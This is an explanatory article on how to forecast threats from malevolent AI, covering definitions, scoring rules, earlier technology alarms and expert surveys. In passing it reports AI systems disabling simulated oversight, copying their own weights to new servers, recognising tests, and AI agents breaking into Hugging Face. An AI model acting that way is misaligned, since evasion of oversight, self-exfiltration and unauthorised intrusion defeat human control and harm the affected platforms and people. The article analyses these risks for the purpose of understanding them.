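# Forecasting whether malevolent AI will become a real threat or fade away

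## What is being forecast

Forecasting malevolent AI means predicting whether artificial intelligence will do serious harm to people, by what route, on what scale and by when. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry, which is about as old as the computer. "Malevolent AI" here means any AI system that works against people, whether because a person directs it to or because it pursues goals its makers never intended. The system need not feel ill will or anything else.

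The definition is wide because people who argue about "AI turning on us" often mean different things. One person may be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot and another of a machine that resists being switched off, so their claims may not contradict each other.

### The meanings of malevolent AI

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous by when and why it happens. The danger can arise before or after deployment (release for use), and it can result from someone's intent, a mistake, the system's surroundings (such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory), or changes the system makes to itself. He thinks the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels is probably the least likely path. He worries most about AI built to do harm, such as an intelligent computer virus, because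 a malicious designer can deliberately add every other kind of fault. He also concedes that people will disagree about which systems are malevolent. The West would apply the term to an AI that enforces religious law for the Islamic State, which would in turn apply it to an AI that enforces liberal democracy.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, uses "malevolent AI" only for systems made dangerous on purpose, and calls their intentional design the strongest argument against people who dismiss AI risk. A sceptic can argue that a particular accident will never happen, he reasons, but nothing can stop someone from deliberately building a dangerous system. This supports the claim that the threat is possible, since people have written computer viruses for decades and some of them will presumably try the same with AI. But a forecaster mostly needs to know how capable their systems would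 be and whether defenders with AI of their own would stop them, and the argument gives little evidence about either.

In misuse, the system is ordinary and only the user means harm. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks that borrows Yampolskiy's grid, gives the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. Small-scale misuse needs no forecast because it already happens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate imagery as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help is still an open question. Several developers added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they could not rule out such help, but it remains hard to say how far the difficulty of obtaining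 and handling materials still holds people back.

Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended, and it can arise without anyone meaning harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts with limited human oversight) to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot because it had learned the wrong goal. The UN's scientific panel on AI, quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary mistakes. Systems make fewer mistakes as they become more competent, but greater competence also makes a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

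These threats need separate forecasts because they depend on different facts. Harm by design depends partly on cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes most criminals. But it also depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and whose safeguards are easier to remove. Misuse depends on how many people want to do harm and what they can get hold of. Misalignment depends on training methods and on how much access companies give their systems. A breakthrough that made AI perfectly obedient would end the worry about misalignment but would not stop terrorists from using AI to do harm.

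The causes can also mix. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, can result from misalignment, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it could also follow from people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues list some possible motives: malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or an emotional attachment to a chatbot. Because of such overlaps, adding separate forecasts together can overstate the total risk. Suppose someone gives a 3% chance to a disaster involving misuse and a 2% chance to one involving misalignment. The chance of at least one disaster is between 3%, if every misalignment disaster also involves misuse, and 5%, if the two never coincide.

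### The possible outcomes

For any one of these threats, a warning made today can stand in one of five positions at a later date:

- The threat has materialised in full, meaning that the feared harm occurred at the feared scale.
- It has materialised at a smaller scale. Someone predicted a collapse of the power grid, say, and a town lost electricity for a day.
- People prevented it, and without their efforts the harm would have come.
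- It was never real, and the harm would not have come even if everyone had ignored the warning.
- It is still pending. The conditions for the harm are building up or waiting for a trigger.

The last three cases look the same to an observer because no disaster happens in any of them. To tell prevention from a false alarm, one would have to know what would have happened without the precautions, which nobody can observe. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports an argument from AI optimists that most doomsday scenarios, including the Y2K computer bug, failed to come true because people fixed the problems in time. If this is right, the absence of disaster is a reason to keep fixing problems rather than to skip the work.

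A pending threat is just as hard to tell from a false alarm. Suppose there are two theories, one in which AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe every year and another in which it carries none. Ten years without a catastrophe are certain under the second theory and have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under the first. Someone who initially considered the theories equally likely should still give the dangerous one a probability of about 47% after those ten years. If the risk is low now and grows as systems become more capable, the early years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence.

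An AI system might behave well for years and pass every test while waiting for a chance to cause harm. Yampolskiy repeats this concern from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it the "treacherous turn". Nobody has shown a system doing this over years, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is part of a test, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

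### The official assessment of the present

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official view of the current risk of loss of control. It was published in February with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as those in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to bring this about. A system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In laboratories, models had disabled simulated oversight, and in one study a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. But agents at the time lost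 track of long tasks and could not reliably get past the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about the future, with some finding human extinction plausible and others finding such outcomes implausible. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025.

The UN's panel of 40 experts went further in September 2026, when it published a brief on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the break-in combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment in a real system. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as a sign of safety. Yoshua Bengio chaired the February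 report and co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are less independent than they might seem. They also define loss of control differently. For the panel, it means that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, which is a much lower bar than being unable to regain control.

### Writing a question that resolves

Definitions like these determine which event a probability refers to. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?*, complain that the field deals in futures that "can neither be proven or disproven" and that one can only judge for plausibility. This criticism fits the claim "AI will turn on us". The claim has no date, so it can never turn out false, and it is so vague that almost any bad news about AI might make it true.

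To make a forecast about the threat of malevolent AI that can be scored, a forecaster has to specify an event, a threshold, a cause and a date, and should also name who will decide the outcome. For example, a forecaster could ask, "Before 1 January 2031, will an AI agent cause at least $1 billion of damage while pursuing a goal that no person gave it, according to a published investigation by a national government?" This is narrower than the original worry, but two people who disagree today could look up the answer in January 2031.

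Changing any one of these elements produces a different question, with a different probability.

The forecast depends first on what counts as AI causing damage. If disabling its monitoring in a laboratory test counts, the event has already happened. If the event must be a loss of control, the answer depends on how that phrase is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions based on failed oversight, on AI operating outside human control and on AI scheming against people, and argues that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. "Doom" is also ambiguous. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both put the chance of doom at 10% may therefore be forecasting different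 events.

The forecast depends just as much on the threshold for harm. If the threshold is any harm at all instead of $1 billion, the Hugging Face break-in arguably already meets it. Permanent loss of control is a higher threshold and less likely to be met, but it is still not the same as extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control would vary in severity and might leave people alive but marginal.

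The words "that no person gave it" limit the question to cases where the AI's goal did not come from a person. Without them, the question would also count every criminal who uses an AI agent to steal, so the probability would rise and a yes would not be evidence of misalignment. Including them means that someone has to establish where the goal came from, which can be difficult. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers neglected cybersecurity as the default explanation for the July incident, and treats the possibility that the agents had goals of their own as the more serious concern. The question should state in advance how it will be resolved if investigators find both.

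The date is the part of a forecast most easily misreported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times quoted him correctly in its article, but the summary at the top said "this decade", perhaps because a colleague of his had spoken of the end of the decade. This shortened the period from ten years to a little over four. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years.

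### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast of "5%" for an AI catastrophe expresses a degree of belief, meaning that the forecaster would regard a bet at 19 to 1 against the event as fair. For a die, a probability can describe how often a number comes up in many throws, but there is no series of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to count the disasters. Axios is right that no scientific method yields the true odds, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has given such a number himself, told CNN that these estimates are gut feelings. But some people's gut feelings are better than others', and we can find out whose by comparing their forecasts with what happens.

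Forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

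The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and also the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In its common form it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many questions. Here are the scores for two forecasts of the same event:

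| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| 40% | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |

If the event happens, the person who said 5% scores far worse. That doesn't prove that 5% was foolish, since things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Judging the two forecasters takes many questions. If they kept giving 5% and 40% to a long run of similar events, the 40% forecaster would have the better average score if more than 22.5% of the events happened, and the 5% forecaster would if fewer did.

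Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the probability is 5% expects a score of 0.0475 from reporting 5% and 0.17 from reporting 40%.

This scoring method doesn't work for human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to work out the scores, so the middle column of the table is never filled in. Scores can be calculated only if extinction doesn't happen, and then a forecast of 5% always beats 40%, and 0% beats both, even if the true risk was 90%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore always say 0%, whatever they believed.

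Nobody would be left to score an extinction forecast that came true, so anyone deciding how far to trust one has to test the forecaster on something else, such as earlier events that people would survive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists some abilities that researchers already track as possible precursors of loss of control, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. Questions about when those abilities will appear outside the laboratory can have dates and thresholds, so people can check the answers. How much skill at such questions carries over to forecasting extinction is a matter of judgement.

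## What earlier alarms can and cannot show

People have predicted disaster from new technology many times, and most of the disasters have not arrived. Whether a forecaster can conclude from this that the fear of malevolent AI will probably fade too depends on why the earlier predictions failed and which ones the forecaster counts.

### The "crying wolf" argument

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proven wrong. He writes that the New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s some writers thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis thinks these stories spread because frightening news draws a larger audience than good news, and because companies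 and commentators have learned to profit from that.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, made a similar case in Scientific American in 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he wrote that every past apocalyptic prediction had failed and that AI was developing slowly enough to leave plenty of time for fail-safe systems. Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, a reply to a speech Elon Musk gave that year, claimed that nobody was trying to build a universal AI because the market wanted specialised ones. These forecasts now look wrong. DeepMind and OpenAI were already working towards general AI in 2017, and nine years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If failed predictions count against people who raise alarms, they should also count against sceptics.

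Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, gives a more careful version. In his account, intellectuals first show that some danger would end civilisation if it became extreme enough. Some of them then use much looser assumptions to describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, though usually no one has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor still thinks we should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

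This explains how concern fades, but the danger may not fade with it. Public fear of nuclear war declined after the Cold War, but thousands of warheads remain. The two sceptics disagree about this threat, with Lewis, in CSIS's commentary, treating global nuclear war as the only technological catastrophe that was an existential threat and Landau-Taylor listing it among the failed prophecies.

The usual reply is that AI differs because many of the people who know the technology best are giving the warning. In 2008 some people, mostly outside physics, feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists checked the calculations and found no danger. Nobody can offer the same reassurance about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind current systems, think the danger is real,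 and other experts think they are wrong.

Critics also accuse AI researchers of having raised false alarms. They often cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early language model. But OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam, and did not predict a catastrophe. Most warnings of extinction either have no date or have one that is still to come. Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium that the careful writers are never proved wrong, but that also means nobody can count their warnings as failures.

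### Six earlier alarms

The following six cases include hits as well as misses:

| Alarm | What people feared | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air war (1930s) | Bombers would wipe out European civilisation | Held disarmament talks, which failed | War came and bombers destroyed cities, but civilisation survived |
| Overpopulation (1968) | Mass starvation in the 1970s | Grew more food and promoted birth control | The population doubled without famine on that scale |
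| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Engineered bacteria would spread disease | Paused some experiments, then set safety rules | The feared epidemic never came |
| Ozone depletion (1974) | Industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer | Phased the gases out under a treaty | A hole opened over Antarctica and is now recovering |
| Y2K bug (1990s) | Computers would fail on 1 January 2000 | Repaired software at great expense | Minor failures |
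| Pandemic (2019) | Tens of millions of deaths in a short time | Locked down and developed vaccines once it began | Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people |

The air war alarm correctly predicted a major war but overestimated its destruction. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. According to Palladium, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century, and probably less than a tenth of the deaths came from new weapons such as tanks and aircraft. Attempts at prevention had failed, so they can't explain why civilisation survived. Baldwin had overestimated what bombers could do. But the war was still the deadliest in history, so it would be odd to class his warning as a false alarm.

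The overpopulation alarm was more clearly wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation, but plant breeders were already raising harvests by then. Their work did prevent hunger, though it had begun long before his warning and did not depend on it. Ehrlich projected one trend forward and mistakenly assumed that people's response to it would not change.

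In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which splice genes from one organism into another. They feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes or antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people. The work resumed under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, and US officials relaxed those rules within a few years. Genetic engineering then spread to laboratories around the world without the feared epidemic. This is fairly good evidence that the warning was wrong, because the harm did not come even after most of the precautions were gone. It also weakens the reply that AI is different because experts are worried, since the biologists who overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA knew more about the subject than anyone else.

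Experts were right about ozone. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases.

Here prevention explains the outcome, and we can be confident of it because scientists can measure the steps between the treaty and the recovery. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that actions under the treaty continued to reduce ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere. The recovery is in line with earlier projections, according to The Daily Star's *Ozone layer on track to recovery within 4 decades*. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since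 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. One mild season could be due to weather in the stratosphere, so the falling concentrations of ozone-depleting substances are better evidence. If current policies stay in place, WMO expects ozone over the Antarctic to return to its 1980 level by around 2066.

Landau-Taylor cites the replacement of CFCs as an example of industry solving its own problems. But he also writes that most wealthy countries mandated the pollution controls of the 1970s, which makes pollution at least partly a case of prevention.

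The pandemic warning is harder to classify. Lewis counts it as a miss in CSIS's list, because a pundit had predicted tens of millions of deaths and Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. That is roughly the number of deaths countries officially reported, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and vaccines prevented many more. Even on the lower figure, someone who warned in 2019 of a deadly pandemic made a better forecast than someone who told people not to worry.

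### Y2K and the prevention problem

The Y2K bug came from storing years as two digits, which could lead a computer to read 2000 as 1900. Forecasts of the damage varied enormously. Some people expected the end of civilisation and stocked up on canned food. In March 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem expected only "a bump in the road" for Americans and more serious trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), cites estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion for worldwide spending on repairs. When the date came, some credit card companies billed customers twice and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, but there were no major disruptions.

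The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between countries, admitted that the full extent of the threat "will never be known", because people had dealt with its most critical parts. Self-defeating forecasts have this problem because they lead people to prevent what they predict, which destroys the evidence that they were right. The economist John Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that this distorts incentives, because people who called for repairs could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while anyone who advised against them risked the blame if something did.

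Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, and his best evidence comes from countries that spent little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. Neither had serious failures, and small businesses and schools that had made no preparations had few or no problems.

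Defenders of the repairs have several answers:

- Some countries had done more than they seemed to. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that Italy's coordinator found the work already finished when he checked with key utilities. Multinational companies had apparently been helping them without telling the government.
- Others benefited from work elsewhere. As Down To Earth points out, software patches for the bug went out worldwide, so they also protected people who had not prepared.
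- Late starters paid less. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and later only a few cents, thanks to automated tools.
- Some failures stayed hidden. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, says that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about theirs.

Another common answer is that countries that spent little had fewer computers to repair. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He also asks why, if relying on other countries' work was enough for Italy, Australia could not have done the same. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's own figures partly support him. Its spending index already adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, yet it runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so having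 fewer computers can't fully explain the 159-fold gap. Cheaper repairs might explain much of it. If the cost per line of code fell from between $1 and $2 to, say, 3 cents, repairs would be 33 to 67 times cheaper.

But the comparison between countries can't settle whether the original warning was right, because the warning was about what would happen if nobody made repairs, and only a few countries skipped them. The low spenders are better evidence that the world could have had the same result for less money. The research firm IDC, cited by Computerworld, put the overspending at about $70 billion, a little over a fifth of its estimate of total spending.

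Part of the alarm was a mistake, and tests revealed it before 2000. In early 1999 experts still projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, would fail. According to the Senate committee, tests late that year put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin finds another early sign in a forecast by the consultancy Gartner, which expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999. That implied about twice as many in 2000, and since 1999 had no critical failures, it implied none in 2000 either.

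A forecaster can partly avoid the prevention problem by making two conditional forecasts, one for what happens if people act on the warning and one for what happens if they don't. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. Suppose an AI researcher gives a 20% chance of disaster without safety work and 2% with it. If companies do the work and no disaster follows, nobody can fairly say the 20% was wrong.

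### The reference class problem

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Malevolent AI could be placed in many reference classes, and their base rates differ widely. A sceptic may choose past technology scares, most of which passed, while a pessimist may choose encounters between humans and less intelligent species, which have often gone badly for those species. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class.

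The problem remains even for someone who only wants to count years without a catastrophe. A simple tool for this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance p every year, and that at first every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n years without the event, each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, so low values become more plausible. The average of p under these weights is the chance of the event next year:

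P(event next year) = 1 / (n + 2)

If we count from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth gave artificial intelligence its name, there have been 70 years without an AI catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of a catastrophe next year. If we count from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there have been 4 years without one, and the rule gives 1/6, or about 17%. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the next ten years is 10/(n + 11), where n is the number of years without one so far. That is about 12% with the first starting date and 67% with the second.

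Both calculations use the same formula and the same uneventful history, and differ only in their starting date. Choosing that date requires a judgement about which years resemble next year. The programs of the 1970s could hardly have harmed anyone, so including those years makes AI look safer than it may be. Starting in 2022 leaves so few years that the answer mostly reflects Laplace's initial assumption, under which an event with no history has a 50% chance of happening in its first year.

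The rule also doesn't account for the kind of event being forecast. It gives anything that hasn't happened since 1956 a 1.4% chance of happening next year, even if it is physically impossible. Base rates are most useful to people who know little about an event's causes. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, and noted that someone who understood why it rises would be far more confident than the rule allows.

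### What is missing from the record

Nobody keeps a complete list of past alarms, so people can choose the cases that suit them. Sceptics cite *The Population Bomb*, while people who worry about AI cite the ozone layer. Both groups leave out obscure scares such as "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines could consume the living world. Palladium notes that this idea never caused much public anxiety. It is also unclear how to count it, because nobody has built such a machine and the fear remains untested.

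A list of past alarms can leave out successful warnings as well as failed ones. A problem that people have fixed no longer looks like a doomsday story, and after a disaster people talk more about the disaster than about the warning. Such a list also omits harms that nobody foresaw. Howard mentions a 1937 report for President Roosevelt on technological trends that failed to anticipate nuclear energy, even though much of the science already existed. He takes this as a reason to distrust predictions about AI. It is equally a reason to distrust a lack of warnings, since the atomic bomb was built within eight years of the report.

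A second selection effect applies only to extinction. If 100 civilisations each faced a danger with a 50% chance of killing everyone, about 50 would survive, and their historians could all truthfully write that no prediction of extinction had ever come true. They would write the same if the danger had been imaginary. Shermer's success rate of zero is therefore the only rate anyone could observe for predictions of human extinction.

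Philosophers disagree about how far to take this point, because a civilisation is also more likely to survive if the risks it faced were low. The effect is much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. If AI had already killed a million people, there would be many witnesses, so the absence of such an event is evidence about current systems.

### What a base rate can contribute

Palladium's essay describes eight earlier fears that gained a popular following: modern war, nuclear blasts, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. If each had a 50% chance of coming true, independent of the others, the chance that all eight would fail was 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If all eight did fail, the record would be strong evidence against the belief that such alarms usually come true.

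The failure of eight earlier alarms is only weak evidence against a 10% risk. If each alarm had a 10% chance of being right, all eight would still be wrong about 43% of the time. If each had a 0.1% chance, all eight would be wrong about 99% of the time. Eight failures are therefore only about 2.3 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Much of the argument about AI is between people who would put the risk at around 0.1% and people who would put it at 10% or more, and the eight failures do little to settle that disagreement.

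Eight also overstates how many of these alarms were fairly tested. The three nuclear fears depended on a nuclear war that has not happened, global warming is still under way, and governments acted against pollution. That leaves three. If each had a 30% chance of coming true, all three would still fail about a third of the time.

Base rates work better for misuse than for loss of control, because criminals and terrorists have adopted many earlier technologies and left cases to count. Earlier alarms also give a forecaster who finds an AI danger plausible some reason to weight serious but limited harm more heavily than the end of civilisation. Baldwin was right that war was coming and Ehrlich was right that the population would grow, but both overestimated the damage. Whether AI is an exception to this pattern depends on evidence about AI itself.

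## What experts and forecasters say when asked

Most published probabilities of an AI disaster come from asking people to estimate them. Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI scientists, had a panel revise its estimates over multiple rounds, held a tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, and put new questions to a standing panel. The estimates range from 0.08% to 70%, mostly because the questions differ but partly because people really disagree.

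### Surveying AI researchers

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. AI Impacts published the survey's fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

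The main risk question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median had doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey, but the mean had risen much less, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. The doubling therefore probably overstates how much more worried researchers had become. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and if many of the answers are 5% or 10%, a slight shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

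The 10% covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs, so it isn't a probability of extinction alone. The question has no deadline and doesn't separate misuse from misalignment.

The survey organisers vary the wording of their questions to see how much it matters. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, and each was asked about outcomes like extinction in two different ways. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question had a median answer of 5% and the fourth had 10%, and the organisers consider the finding robust. The fourth version asked about disasters that happen because people can't control advanced AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different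 respondents answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but wording alone can apparently double the median answer.

Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will become that capable. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the organisers asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Portfolio reports that the organisers do not know why they are so far apart. The same survey could therefore suggest that we have 16 years or 72 years to make AI safe.

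*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives another reason for doubt. Forecasters have tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks them, though the data behind this are limited. The 2042 date fits this pattern because it was 18 years ahead. But the 2016 respondents gave a date 45 years ahead, which doesn't fit, so the later answers may reflect real progress.

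Researchers are also more worried about misuse than about machines with goals of their own. Around 70% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make threats such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The most common worry was false information such as deepfakes, at 83%. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. These results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about something else, but they show that the choice of question can strongly affect how worried researchers appear.

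### Who answers and who is missing

When only a tenth of the people invited to a survey reply, their answers don't represent the whole group unless the others hold similar views. About 760 respondents gave a risk of at least 10%. The share of everyone invited who would have done so could range from about 4%, if all those who didn't answer the question would have given less, to about 96%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible. In 2023 the organisers checked for this problem and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But they could only compare groups they could identify in advance, so they couldn't tell whether people worried about AI were more likely to reply.

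People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the organisers found their invitees through academic publications, where the companies now publish less. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Employees may know about systems the public has never seen, but they also chose to work on these systems, and some own shares in the companies.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked attendees a version of the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, though the wording also differed slightly and the original survey was more than two years older. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave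 a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to go to meetings about it, so a high average there is weak evidence of high risk. Similar selection could lower the average among people who build AI for a living.

### A panel that revises its answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate, and in the extra rounds people can discover that they misunderstood a question. The final answers are still not independent, since everyone has read the same arguments.

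*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that a team from the University of Queensland and MIT ran in late 2025. The 272 participants had more varied jobs than people who write conference papers. They included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

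The experts considered 24 risks from AI, from unfair discrimination to weapons. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm it might cause between late 2025 and late 2030. The levels ranged from negligible to catastrophic, with catastrophic defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. The experts gave estimates for a business-as-usual scenario, in which nobody adds new safeguards, and for one in which governments and companies take cost-effective measures.

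Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure among the five most severe risks was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI that is good at things like deception, hacking and designing weapons. With cost-effective measures, the average probability stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

These figures don't measure how much of the danger comes from malevolent AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, and it overlaps with another risk, "weapons and cyberattacks". Environmental harm and inequality, two of the five risks that stayed above 10%, don't require an AI system to work against anyone. The study lists AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's as a separate risk, but it wasn't among the five most severe.

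### A tournament of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested whether argument and rewards could bring people's forecasts closer together. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Participants made forecasts first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Each mixed team later read the arguments of another mixed team. The organisers offered prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

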